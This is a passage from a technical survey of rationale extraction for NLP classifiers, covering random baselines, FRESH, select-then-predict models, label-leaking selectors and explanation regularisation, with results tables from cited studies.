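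Rounding the mask values weakens the claim that the highly rated tokens are enough by themselves. When rounding removed the low-value tokens completely, superkingdom accuracy fell by 22 points, so the classifier had been using information from tokens that the original mask only partly suppressed.

### Beating the inverse is a low bar

A selection may clearly beat its inverse and still be a poor one. In the "superb" sentence, all eight pairs of tokens that contain "superb", including "superb" and "but", preserve the prediction better than the other seven tokens do.

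Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, identified this problem in systems that learn to select their own rationales. They trained a model on European Court of Human Rights cases to predict which articles of the human rights convention applicants said a state had violated. The model had to base each prediction on about 30% of the paragraphs. An earlier method added a loss that required the selected paragraphs to predict better than the unselected ones. But if three paragraphs matter and the model selects two, it can meet this requirement while missing the third.

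They addressed this with a loss that required the selection to beat a random one. They drew a new random selection for each case on every pass through the training data, and gave the comparison less weight when the two selections overlapped. The results below are averages over five runs. Agreement is the share of the model's top-ranked paragraphs that a legal expert had also selected, measured on 50 cases and reported with its standard deviation.

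| Training loss | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Agreement with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on length only | 0.063 | 0.181 | 51.9% ± 5.7 |
| Must also differ from its inverse | 0.043 | 0.156 | 50.9% ± 3.2 |
| Must also beat a random selection | 0.040 | 0.204 | 53.6% ± 2.3 |

Randomly selected paragraphs matched the expert's choices 35.1% of the time. Comparing with random selections gave the best average on all three measures, but the differences in agreement with the expert are within the variation between runs. The two added losses also differ, since the inverse version (the best of three that Chalkidis and colleagues tried) compares the network's internal representations and the random version compares its predicted probabilities.

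The network mixes information across paragraphs before it applies the mask, so the unselected paragraphs may still contain information from the selected ones. An inverted selection is a clean control only if the selected paragraphs are removed before any mixing.

### Training on the inverse

The identity doesn't apply when researchers train a new classifier on each selection, because f is no longer the same function. In the early test of this kind by Zaidan and colleagues, the classifier trained on the highlights alone did worst, but it had to label complete reviews after learning only from short phrases. Treating each highlighted phrase as a separate training example improved its accuracy somewhat.

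In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) replaced words with noise, such as random other words, to avoid shortening the texts. They predicted that noise in the human rationales would lower accuracy on both familiar and out-of-domain data. They expected noise in the rest of the text to lower accuracy on familiar data too, but to help, in relative terms, on out-of-domain data.

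The prediction comes from a linear model with two features. In a film review, x₁ could be the reviewer's opinion and x₂ the genre. The label depends only on x₁, but the two features are correlated because they share a cause. If the classifier observes x₁ perfectly, linear regression gives x₂ a weight of zero. If x₁ is noisy, x₂ becomes useful as a clue to its true value. In the simplest case, where all the model's coefficients and other variances are 1 and the noise in x₁ has variance v, the weights are:

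weight of x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2v)

weight of x₂ = v / (3 + 2v)

With no noise in x₁, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. At v = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as the noise grows they approach 0 and 0.5. Noise in x₂ has the opposite effect if x₁ is already somewhat noisy. Kaushik and colleagues argue that neural networks also work with noisy features because they learn imperfect representations from limited data. They acknowledge that extending the two-feature model to real text is speculative.

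The human rationales were either ordinary highlights or the words that editors had changed to reverse a text's label. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when noise replaced all the human rationales or all the remaining words.

| Classifier and task | Words replaced | Familiar data | Out-of-domain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, film reviews | Human rationales | About −11 | −28.7 (Yelp) |
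| Support vector machine, film reviews | All other words | About −10 | +1.5 (Yelp) |
| BERT, e-SNLI | Human rationales | About −20 | −21.3 to −31.5 |
| BERT, e-SNLI | All other words | −6.2 | −2.3 to −5.5 |

On familiar film reviews, the two replacements reduced performance by almost the same amount, so a test on that data alone would suggest that the highlighted words had no special value. On Yelp reviews, the effects of the two replacements clearly differed. The other words in a film review include genre terms such as "horror" and "romance", which an earlier classifier had treated as strongly negative and strongly positive. Such associations help with film reviews but are useless for judging a restaurant.

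Out-of-domain accuracy rose only for film reviews. On e-SNLI it fell, though less than it did with noise in the human rationales. When the words to replace were selected using attention, the results did not follow the predicted pattern, which suggests that the effect depends on which words the annotators chose. A random selection of the same size would test this more directly.

### Rules for a fair comparison

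To compare human, inverted, random and gradient-based signals, we must select the same number of tokens with each signal in every text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives every explanation method the same token budget within a text, because phrase explanations usually contain more tokens than single-word ones. However, its random baseline matches only the average budget across the dataset. Matching the budget for each text is safer, because 20 tokens are a much larger share of a short post than of a long review.

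Full inversion selects as many tokens as the human rationale only if the annotators highlighted exactly half the text. The inverted signal should therefore be drawn from the tokens outside the human rationale and match its size. An experimenter who also wants to test the full inverse can compare it with equally large random selections.

The selections should also be equally fragmented. Annotators tend to mark phrases, while gradients often pick scattered words, and an intact phrase may help a classifier or a reader more than the same number of isolated words. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to guess the sentiment of 100 film reviews from excerpts. They matched the random excerpts to the model's rationales in total length and average number of separate pieces.

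This was a hard baseline to beat. With 10% of the text visible, people guessed correctly 61% of the time from the model's rationales and 63% from random excerpts. The rationales had a clear advantage only when the excerpts were longer. At 50% of the text, the F1 score for negative reviews was 0.78 with rationales and 0.70 with random excerpts. (Shen and colleagues report a significant difference at the 10% level, but their test compares how often people answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right.)

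The experimenter can build a control for the human signal by moving the highlights to random positions while keeping their lengths. The gradient signal needs either its own control of scattered words or a procedure that selects the phrases with the highest total scores.

In training experiments, each signal also needs its own tuning. If an added loss has a weight that suits human highlights, that weight may be too high or too low for random tokens. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that the best weight varied greatly with the loss function and the amount of data. Every signal should get the same number of tuning trials, and the experimenter should choose the settings on validation data. Zaidan and colleagues tuned each method separately, but their method with rationales had three settings to adjust and the ordinary classifier had one. A random control with the same three settings would remove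 the advantage of having more settings to tune.

Random selection needs several draws as well as several training runs. In the "superb" sentence, 7 of the 36 random pairs beat the gradient pair on both metrics. An experimenter who drew only one pair would have about a one in five chance of concluding that random selection was better.

With several random draws, researchers can also estimate how much of a gain comes from having any selection at all. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests whether explanations help to predict Llama-3's answers to altered inputs. Showing the sentence that an attribution method ranked highest improved exact-match accuracy by 16.9 points. Random sentences improved it by an average of 4.5 points over three seeds, so about a quarter of the gain did not depend on choosing the right sentence.

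The experimenter must also decide whether to draw random training targets once or redraw them on every pass. The classifier may memorise fixed targets, while redrawn targets average out to nearly equal weight on every eligible token. These are different controls, so researchers should report which one they used.

All the signals should concern the same label. Annotators usually justify the correct label, while experimenters usually compute gradients for the predicted one, so they should report results for correct and incorrect predictions separately.

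### What the possible results would show

The table assumes that the comparison follows these rules and that the differences are larger than the variation between runs and draws.

| Where the signal acts | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a fixed classifier | Human rationales do no better than whole-text draws | No evidence that the classifier relied on the highlights more than on other tokens |
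| Explaining a fixed classifier | Human rationales beat random draws on comprehensiveness only | The prediction depends on the highlights, but they need the surrounding words |
| Explaining a fixed classifier | Human rationales beat random draws on sufficiency only | The highlights preserve the prediction, but the remaining text also supports it |
| Explaining a fixed classifier | Gradients beat human rationales, and both beat random draws | The classifier relied partly on words that the annotators left out |
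| Explaining a fixed classifier | Human rationales beat random draws, but gradients do not | The gradient scores missed evidence that the classifier used |
| Training target | Human and random targets help equally | The added loss helps, whichever tokens it favours |
| Training target | Human targets beat whole-text draws, which beat outside draws | The highlighted tokens in particular help |
| Training target | Gradient and human targets help equally, and both beat random ones | The choice of tokens matters, but it does not require annotators |
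| Training target | Human targets beat random ones only on out-of-domain data | The highlights steer the classifier away from patterns specific to the training source |

A tie is informative only if the test set is large enough to reveal a difference. Zaidan and colleagues tested on 200 reviews, where an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about two points. To reduce the noise, they trained on nine overlapping sets of reviews and counted, for each test review, how many of the nine classifiers were right under each method. They then calculated how often randomly swapping the two methods' counts would produce a difference as large as the one observed. The same test would work for human and random targets.

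## Letting the classifier see only the selected tokens

A select-then-predict model removes everything except the rationale before passing the text to the classifier. The classifier cannot use any other tokens, so nobody has to estimate which ones it relied on. The system that Lei and colleagues built in 2016 works this way, but it is hard to train. The selector either keeps or drops each token, and this all-or-nothing choice has no useful gradient. The selector therefore has to sample selections at random and learn from how well the classifier does with each, which makes the results unstable.

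### FRESH

Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by training the parts one after another. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), has four steps:

1. Train a BERT classifier on the full texts and use it to score every token. They tried gradients and attention weights.
2. Turn the scores into a rationale of k tokens. The top-k rule takes the k highest-scoring tokens wherever they are. The contiguous rule takes the unbroken span of k tokens with the highest total score.
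3. Optionally, train an extractor to predict which tokens step 2 selected. Otherwise, use the rationales from step 2 directly.
4. Train a new classifier on the rationales and labels alone. At test time, it again receives only the rationale.

Suppose the first classifier reads "The plot is thin but I loved every minute!" and scores "loved" 0.5, "thin" 0.3, "every" 0.1 and everything else 0. With k = 2, the top-k rule selects "thin" and "loved", while the contiguous rule selects "loved every".

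The table gives average F1 scores over five runs. Evidence Inference consists of clinical trial abstracts, each labelled with the effect the trial found. The last column gives scores for a BERT version of Lei and colleagues' system, using the better of the two span rules.

| Dataset (share of text kept) | Full text | Gradients, contiguous | Gradients, top-k | Attention, contiguous | Attention, top-k | Joint training |
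|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (20%) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AG News (20%) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference (10%) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Movies (30%) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC (20%) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

On Movies and MultiRC, the best version of FRESH came within 0.01 of the full-text classifier. The gap was largest on SST, where 20% of an average sentence is about three words. Neither scoring method was best everywhere, and the span rule changed the score by at most 0.05. FRESH was also more stable than joint training. On SST with the contiguous rule, joint training scored from 0.49 to 0.83, while FRESH with attention stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

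These results date from 2020, and some of the full-text scores were low even then, perhaps because Jain and colleagues fine-tuned only the top two layers of each model. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) reports 0.83 on the same split of Evidence Inference for a full-text classifier built on the same pretrained model. FRESH might therefore trail a stronger full-text classifier by more, although better training would probably help FRESH too.

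### Human highlights or random tokens instead of scores

The second classifier can learn from any selection, so human highlights or random tokens could replace the scores. Jain and colleagues did not train a classifier on random tokens, which makes it hard to tell how much the scores contributed. They did test human readers, who labelled 84% of film reviews correctly from a random unbroken span covering 30% of the review, and 92% from a span chosen by FRESH. On MultiRC, readers got 65% right with random spans and 69% with FRESH. Much of FRESH's accuracy on these datasets may therefore come from seeing a fair amount of text. Training a classifier on random selections of the same size would show whether it does.

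A classifier can be more accurate when it sees only human highlights than when it sees the full text. In *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, Holvoet (2025) trained a BERT classifier on the human rationales in FEVER that reached 94% accuracy, compared with 92% for one trained on the full texts. But new texts have no human highlights, so this result shows only the accuracy that would be possible if a model selected exactly the same tokens as the annotators.

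Highlights can also reveal the label in ways unrelated to what the words mean. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) trained BERT on full texts and human rationales together. On e-SNLI, this model labelled nearly 100% of the sentence pairs correctly from the rationales, while ordinary BERT got 90% from the full text. They attribute this to highlighting rules that differed by label. If nothing in the first sentence is highlighted, for example, the pair is probably neutral.

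A practical system needs an extractor that can imitate the annotators on new texts. Jain and colleagues added human highlights for 20%, 50% or 100% of the training texts to the extractor's score-based targets. This raised accuracy slightly on Evidence Inference and had no effect on MultiRC.

### Setting the length

Jain and colleagues set k to the average share of the text that annotators highlighted, rounded to the nearest 10%, or to 20% for datasets without highlights. The 30% for Movies comes from the test reviews, which annotators marked more thoroughly.

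They also tried a global budget, which keeps the total rationale length for the dataset the same but lets some texts have longer rationales than others. In five of their ten comparisons with contiguous spans, it did significantly worse than a fixed share per text, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. With the top-k rule, they found no significant differences. They nonetheless describe the results of the two approaches as about equal.

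The flexible method from Chrysostomou and Aletras is the ISR system that Namazov and colleagues tested on court cases. For each text, it tries six attribution methods, both span rules and lengths up to a fixed maximum, then chooses the rationale whose removal changes the classifier's probabilities most.

When only the length was flexible, the average rationale shrank from 20% of the text to 16% on SST and AG News and 15% on MultiRC, and from 10% to 7% on Evidence Inference. The next table compares the best fixed settings for each metric with all three settings chosen separately for each text. Both metrics are normalised, so higher is better.

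| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, best fixed | Comprehensiveness, flexible | Sufficiency, best fixed | Sufficiency, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| AG News | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| MultiRC | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The gains in comprehensiveness are unsurprising, because the flexible method selects the candidate whose removal changes the model's output most, and comprehensiveness measures nearly the same thing. A fair control would search through as many random candidates as the flexible method does. Sufficiency, which the search does not optimise, fell on all four datasets, partly because the rationales were shorter.

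The flexible method explains a classifier that was given the full text. Its rationales could also serve as input for a second classifier, as in FRESH, but Chrysostomou and Aletras did not test this.

### Results on out-of-domain data

In their separate study of out-of-domain data, Chrysostomou and Aletras trained FRESH classifiers on one set of reviews and tested them on others. These are some of the average F1 scores with the top-k rule, on a scale from 0 to 100:

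| Trained on | Tested on | Full text | Scaled attention | DeepLift | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 90.1 | 87.7 | 84.4 | 76.3 |
| SST | IMDB | 84.3 | 81.8 | 64.0 | 55.0 |
| SST | Yelp | 87.9 | 88.1 | 75.4 | 59.6 |
| Yelp | SST | 86.8 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 67.7 |
| Pantry products | Musical instruments | 64.5 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 40.1 |

With scaled attention or DeepLift, FRESH was not significantly worse than the full-text classifier in 5 of the 12 out-of-domain tests. The choice of scoring method mattered much more than in the original experiments. When FRESH was trained on SST and tested on IMDB, scaled attention and gradient × input differed by 27 points. But scaled attention was not always the safest choice, as it scored 27 points below the full-text classifier when trained on Yelp and tested on SST.

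They also tested HardKuma, a jointly trained system that learns how many tokens to keep. It did not differ significantly from a full-text classifier in 9 of the 12 tests, but this was an easier comparison because both used an LSTM, an older type of network that was usually less accurate than BERT. When trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, HardKuma scored 47.2 and the full-text LSTM 41.0, both below the score of about 50 expected from guessing between two equally common labels. FRESH with the better of scaled attention and DeepLift beat HardKuma in 16 of the 18 tests, including those on familiar data.

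The length of HardKuma's rationales also depended heavily on the training data. It kept 57% of an average SST snippet after training on SST, but only 17% after training on the much longer IMDB reviews.

Chrysostomou and Aletras found no consistent relationship between a scoring method's sufficiency and comprehensiveness and how well it works in FRESH. Only 4 of 36 correlations were significant. Each correlation compared only a handful of scoring methods, so the test could have missed all but the strongest relationships.

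### Teaching the selector with human rationales

Carton, Kanoria and Tan asked why human highlights, which seem so informative, often fail to make select-then-predict models more accurate. They trained the selector and classifier jointly and added a loss for each token on which the selector disagreed with the annotators. This gave the results in the "plain supervision" column, as accuracy in per cent:

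| Dataset | BERT, full text | Selector without highlights | Plain supervision | Best modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

Plain supervision penalizes a missed highlighted token and an extra token equally. To test whether both errors do equal harm, the researchers gave ordinary BERT the human rationales from MultiRC and corrupted them at random. The intact rationales raised accuracy from 68% to 74%. Dropping about 40% of their tokens erased this gain, while adding the same number of unhighlighted tokens did much less harm. On FEVER and e-SNLI, a selector would have to find more than 90% of the highlighted tokens to improve accuracy.

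They then tried four changes to the training. The table shows each change's estimated effect on accuracy, in percentage points, from a regression over all the models they trained.

| Change | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise missed highlights more than extra tokens | +1.7 | +0.7 | +0.5 (not significant) |
| Select whole sentences | +1.5 | +0.1 (not significant) | Not tested |
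| Tag tokens as important or unimportant instead of hiding any | +1.2 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Ignore highlights that lead the classifier to the wrong label | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.6 | −3.2 |

The best models beat ordinary BERT by 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, but only the first two gains are significant. All three models used the tags, so their classifiers could read the full text. The gains therefore show that highlights can guide a classifier, but they don't show that it can work without the other tokens.

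Carton and colleagues also picked the best model from 72 variants for MultiRC and FEVER, and from 36 for e-SNLI, which gives the modified models an advantage over the baselines. They did not include a control with random targets.

### How a selection can give away the label

Jain and colleagues call their rationales "faithful by construction", which is true of the second classifier. But the selector reads the whole text, so its choice of tokens can carry information that the tokens do not. Suppose it passes on only a full stop from every positive review and only a comma from every negative one. The classifier can learn this code and match the selector's accuracy. The full stop is then exactly what the classifier used, but it does not explain why the review counts as positive. A selector could also encode the label in the number or position of the tokens.

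Holvoet tested whether this happens on FEVER. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim requires seeing the claim, and a BERT classifier trained on the passages alone got only 53% of the validation examples right. Holvoet trained a selector and a classifier jointly and, in some runs, penalised the selector for choosing any words from the claim. She then gave the same rationales to a separate classifier that had been trained on full texts and could not have learned a code. The table shows validation accuracy for the best run of each kind.

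| Share of text kept | Penalty for selecting the claim | Share of claim selected | Jointly trained classifier | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | No | 93% | 88% | 81% |
| 10% | Yes | 0% | 82% | 49% |
| 20% | Yes | 0% | 82% | 49% |

With the penalty, the jointly trained classifier was right 82% of the time without seeing any of the claim. The separate classifier's score of 49% is weaker evidence by itself, because it had never seen such fragments in training. But the classifier trained on whole passages without claims didn't have that problem and still did little better than chance. The extra information must have come from the selector's choice of tokens. For example, the rationale for a claim about Papua consisted almost entirely of "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia", repeated several times, and the classifier answered "supports".

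Some selectors learned to do this without the penalty. Across runs, they selected between 2% and 94% of the claim, and some models that selected only 2% to 4% still had 75% to 77% test accuracy. Holvoet could not work out how the selectors encoded the label. One way to investigate would be to train a classifier on the positions of the selected tokens, with the words blanked out.

The results on MultiRC are less convincing. Models that selected no tokens from the question or answer reached 60% and 64% test accuracy, but always choosing the more common label would give 57%.

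Holvoet reduced the problem with a loss that penalises differences between the jointly trained classifier and the separate one on the same rationale. The average accuracy gap between the two classifiers fell from 21 points to 8 for rationales covering 10% of the text, and from 11 points to 3 for those covering 20%.

FRESH is less prone to this problem because its selector gets no feedback from the second classifier, so the two cannot develop a shared code. Its selections can still be one-sided. If the first classifier labels the example review positive and ranks tokens by signed gradients, the selection may include "loved every minute" and leave out "thin". The second classifier would then mostly repeat the first one's prediction.

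### How joint training creates a code

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, explain how a meaningless token can become linked to a label even if the dataset contains no such link. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. Knowing that a review contains a full stop then says nothing about its label:

P(positive | full stop) = P(positive) = 0.5

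But the classifier sees a full stop only when the selector g picks it, so it learns a different probability:

P(positive | full stop selected by g)

Early in training, the selector might happen to pick full stops from 60 positive reviews and 40 negative ones. The classifier learns that a full stop is weak evidence for a positive label. The selector then gets better results by picking full stops from positive reviews, which strengthens that association. In one example that Liu and colleagues chose by hand, the entire rationale for a positive rating of a beer's appearance was a full stop.

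They support this account with a selector that received no reward for accuracy and picked about 10% of each beer review at random. A classifier trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy in training, whereas one trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same selections. But this is weak evidence for a code, because training did not reward the selector for signalling the label. The classifier also did poorly on validation reviews, so it had probably memorised the training examples.

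Their check for codes is more useful. They train a third network, the attacker, to select tokens that make the classifier give the wrong label. If the classifier treats a full stop as positive, the attacker only has to select one from a negative review, but if the classifier relies on real praise, the review will often contain none to select. Their method, A2I, also trains the classifier to give each of the two labels a probability of 0.5 when its input is the attacker's selection.

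An obvious objection is that negative reviews can contain real praise, which the classifier should not learn to ignore. Liu and colleagues answer with a calculation. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a certain kind of praise, and P₂ the share of negative reviews that do. If the selector picks it from the positive reviews and the attacker from the negative ones, the classifier's probability of "positive" settles at:

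1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

If all positive reviews and half the negative ones contain the praise, this probability is 0.83. If the praise is equally common in both, the probability is 0.75, so the classifier still treats it as positive. But the same formula would also give 0.75 for full stops. A2I therefore makes a code less useful to the selector without ruling it out. The selector can do better by choosing evidence that is rare in the other class.

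In the experiments, attacks succeeded very often against ordinary jointly trained classifiers, but about half the time, close to chance, against those trained with A2I. The table shows how A2I changed accuracy and agreement with human highlights (F1) when the selector kept about 10% of the text.

| Reviews | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, A2I | Agreement, ordinary | Agreement, A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
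| Beer appearance | 79.7 | 82.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer aroma | 82.9 | 86.3 | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer palate | 84.7 | 86.6 | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel location | 97.5 | 97.5 | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel service | 97.5 | 97.0 | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 96.0 | 96.5 | 31.6 | 36.4 |

The ordinary system was 97.5% accurate on hotel service, although its rationales had little in common with the human highlights. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee a sensible rationale. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, since guests who like the service probably praise other things too. When Liu and colleagues added A2I to a stronger system in which the selector and classifier share an encoder, agreement with the human highlights rose by 0.2 to 6.9 points. They used a single random seed for all the text experiments, so the smallest gains may be noise.

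### One model that classifies the full text and learns a mask

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) instead uses a model called RTP, which reads the full text and produces a prediction together with a mask for each possible label. The masks have the same form as in Brinner and Zarrieß's earlier method, MaRC.

RTP learns to classify from the full texts in the usual way. To train the mask for the correct label, it creates two altered copies of each text, one that keeps the tokens with high mask values and one that keeps the rest. The same model classifies both copies. The loss is lower when the first copy gets the correct label and the second gets a low probability for that label. The model is never trained to classify the altered copies, so it has little opportunity to learn a code such as "full stop means positive".

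Brinner and Zarrieß tested RTP on Movies and on INAS, a set of 954 titles and abstracts about invasive species, labelled with the hypotheses they address. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Method | Movies: F1 | Movies: sufficiency | Movies: comprehensiveness | INAS: F1 | INAS: sufficiency | INAS: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, Shapley sampling | 0.965 | −0.029 | 0.827 | 0.776 | −0.012 | 0.587 |
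| Standard classifier, MaRC | 0.965 | 0.036 | 0.478 | 0.776 | 0.040 | 0.459 |
| Selector and classifier | 0.930 | −0.024 | 0.210 | 0.753 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| Selector, classifier and a network that reads the unselected tokens | 0.955 | 0.003 | 0.354 | 0.703 | 0.017 | 0.472 |
| RTP | 0.975 | −0.029 | 0.851 | 0.777 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

RTP classified at least as well as the standard classifier, while the select-then-predict models did worse. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute RTP's small advantage to variation between training runs. On Movies, RTP's rationales also matched the human highlights better than those of the other methods that did not learn from highlights. RTP's F1 was 0.54 when it selected as many tokens as the annotators, compared with 0.51 for the selector and classifier, and 0.43 for Shapley sampling. It produces its rationale in the same pass as its prediction, whereas Shapley sampling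 and MaRC need hundreds of passes per text.

The faithfulness scores are harder to compare. RTP had the best comprehensiveness on both datasets, but its sufficiency on INAS was worse than that of the other four methods in the table. As with MaRC, its training rewards almost the same properties that the two metrics measure. Because the masks and predictions come from shared layers, training the masks may have made the classifier more sensitive to missing words. Brinner and Zarrieß report only one random baseline per dataset. Testing random masks on RTP itself would show how much of its comprehensiveness comes from choosing the right tokens.

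## Training a classifier towards human rationales

Explanation regularisation lets the classifier read the whole text and uses human rationales only during training. The loss has two parts:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The classification loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The explanation loss is the distance between the classifier's attributions and the human rationale, and λ sets the weight of the explanation loss.

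Training recomputes the attributions at every step, so the attribution method has to be fast and differentiable. Attention weights and gradient × input meet both conditions, although gradient × input requires differentiating the gradient itself. The guided attribution is the method that supplies the scores for the explanation loss.

### Turning highlights into a target

Annotators give each token a 1 or a 0, but attention weights are fractions that add up to 1. The usual solution is to divide each 1 by the number of highlighted tokens. If an annotator highlighted "loved every minute" in "The plot is thin but I loved every minute!", each of those three words gets a target of 1/3 and the other seven tokens get 0.

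Mathew and colleagues made a softer target for HateXplain by averaging the annotators' highlights and applying a softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. A temperature setting controls how concentrated these fractions are. With one annotator and a temperature of 1, each highlighted word in the example would get 0.18 and every other token 0.07, so 46% of the target attention would still be outside the rationale. A lower temperature reduces that share.

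Gradient × input scores don't have to add up to 1, so researchers can keep the 0s and 1s as targets. If they use absolute scores, the loss also penalises high scores on unhighlighted words that count against the label, such as "thin".

### Choosing the distance

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, compared six ways to measure the distance. For a token with target t and attribution score a, four of them work as follows:

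- Absolute error averages |a − t| over the tokens.
- Squared error averages (a − t)², so one large error costs more than several small ones.
- KL divergence averages t × log(t/a). Unhighlighted tokens have a target of 0 and add nothing, so only the scores of the highlighted tokens count.
- Order loss compares each highlighted token with the highest-scoring unhighlighted token, whose score is m. If a is below m, the loss grows by (a/m − 1)². Otherwise it stays the same.

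Suppose a text has four tokens and the annotator highlighted the first two, so the targets are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The table shows the loss for three possible attributions.

| Attribution scores | Absolute error | Squared error | KL divergence | Order loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.014 | 0.041 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0 | 0.200 | 0.060 | 0.159 | 0.25 |

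The attribution in the bottom row is worst on every measure, because an unhighlighted token outranks a highlighted one. The middle row has the lowest squared error because its scores are even. The top row has the lowest KL divergence because its highlighted tokens have 0.9 of the weight, compared with 0.8 in the middle row. Order loss is zero for both, since it only requires highlighted tokens to outrank unhighlighted ones. Joshi and colleagues expect this tolerance to help when some of the highlights are wrong.

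They tested the distances with gradient × input as the guided attribution. The table gives classification scores on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over three runs. MNLI contains sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, but from more varied sources.

| Explanation loss | SST | SST to Yelp | SST to Movies | e-SNLI | e-SNLI to MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
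| Absolute error | 94.1 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Squared error | 94.3 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 79.0 | 54.2 |
| KL divergence | 94.6 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 73.7 | 46.6 |
| Order loss | 94.4 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |

Of the distances compared, absolute error did best on out-of-domain reviews, while order loss did best on MNLI but worst on the reviews. The differences on Movies are uncertain, because the standard deviation between runs was 6.8 points without regularisation and 10.2 with order loss. These scores measure only classification, so they don't show whether the classifiers relied more on the highlighted words.

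### How one layer can satisfy the loss

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz studied that question by computing attributions that the loss had not guided. They trained BigBird, a BERT-like model for long texts, on SST with absolute error, and ran each setting with 15 random seeds.

They guided three attributions in separate experiments: top-layer attention, which covers only the last layer; attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers; and gradient × input, which also depends on the whole network. As checks, they added two attributions that they did not guide, ALTI and DecompX, which split each layer's output into contributions from individual tokens and trace these through the network. These two did best in faithfulness tests on the ordinary classifier, but they need too much time and memory for use in training.

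The first five numeric columns below show agreement with the human highlights on SST. Each of these values is the chance, in per cent, that a random highlighted token outranks a random unhighlighted one, so a random ranking would score 50. The last column is the F1 score on Movies.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX | F1, Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
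| No explanation loss | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 91.0 |
| Joint, guiding attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 93.1 |
| Joint, guiding rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 92.7 |
| Joint, guiding gradient × input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 91.1 |
| Constrained, guiding attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 90.6 |
| Constrained, guiding rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 89.6 |
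| Constrained, guiding gradient × input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 75.8 |

Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses. When it guided top-layer attention, agreement between that attention and human rationales rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement stayed at about 50.6 for gradient × input and hardly changed for DecompX, although it rose by 5.5 points for ALTI. Measured layer by layer, agreement changed only at the top. Attributions that training did not guide were about as similar between a regularised and an ordinary classifier as between two ordinary classifiers trained with different seeds.

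A classifier's top-layer attention can match the human rationale while its prediction depends on other tokens, because the top layer attends to representations that already contain information from those tokens. Suppose a two-layer classifier relies on "thin", but the annotator highlighted only "loved". In the first layer, the position of "loved" can take in information from "thin". In the top layer, the position that produces the prediction can then attend only to "loved". Top-layer attention is now 1 for "loved" and 0 for "thin", as the loss requires, but the prediction still depends on "thin".

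A loss on attention rollout is harder to lower in this way. Rollout averages each layer's attention with a link from every position to itself, then multiplies the layers together. In the example, "loved" and "thin" would each get 0.25, and the other 0.5 would go to the position that produces the prediction (if that position attends only to itself in the first layer). To lower the loss, the classifier would have to change its first layer too.

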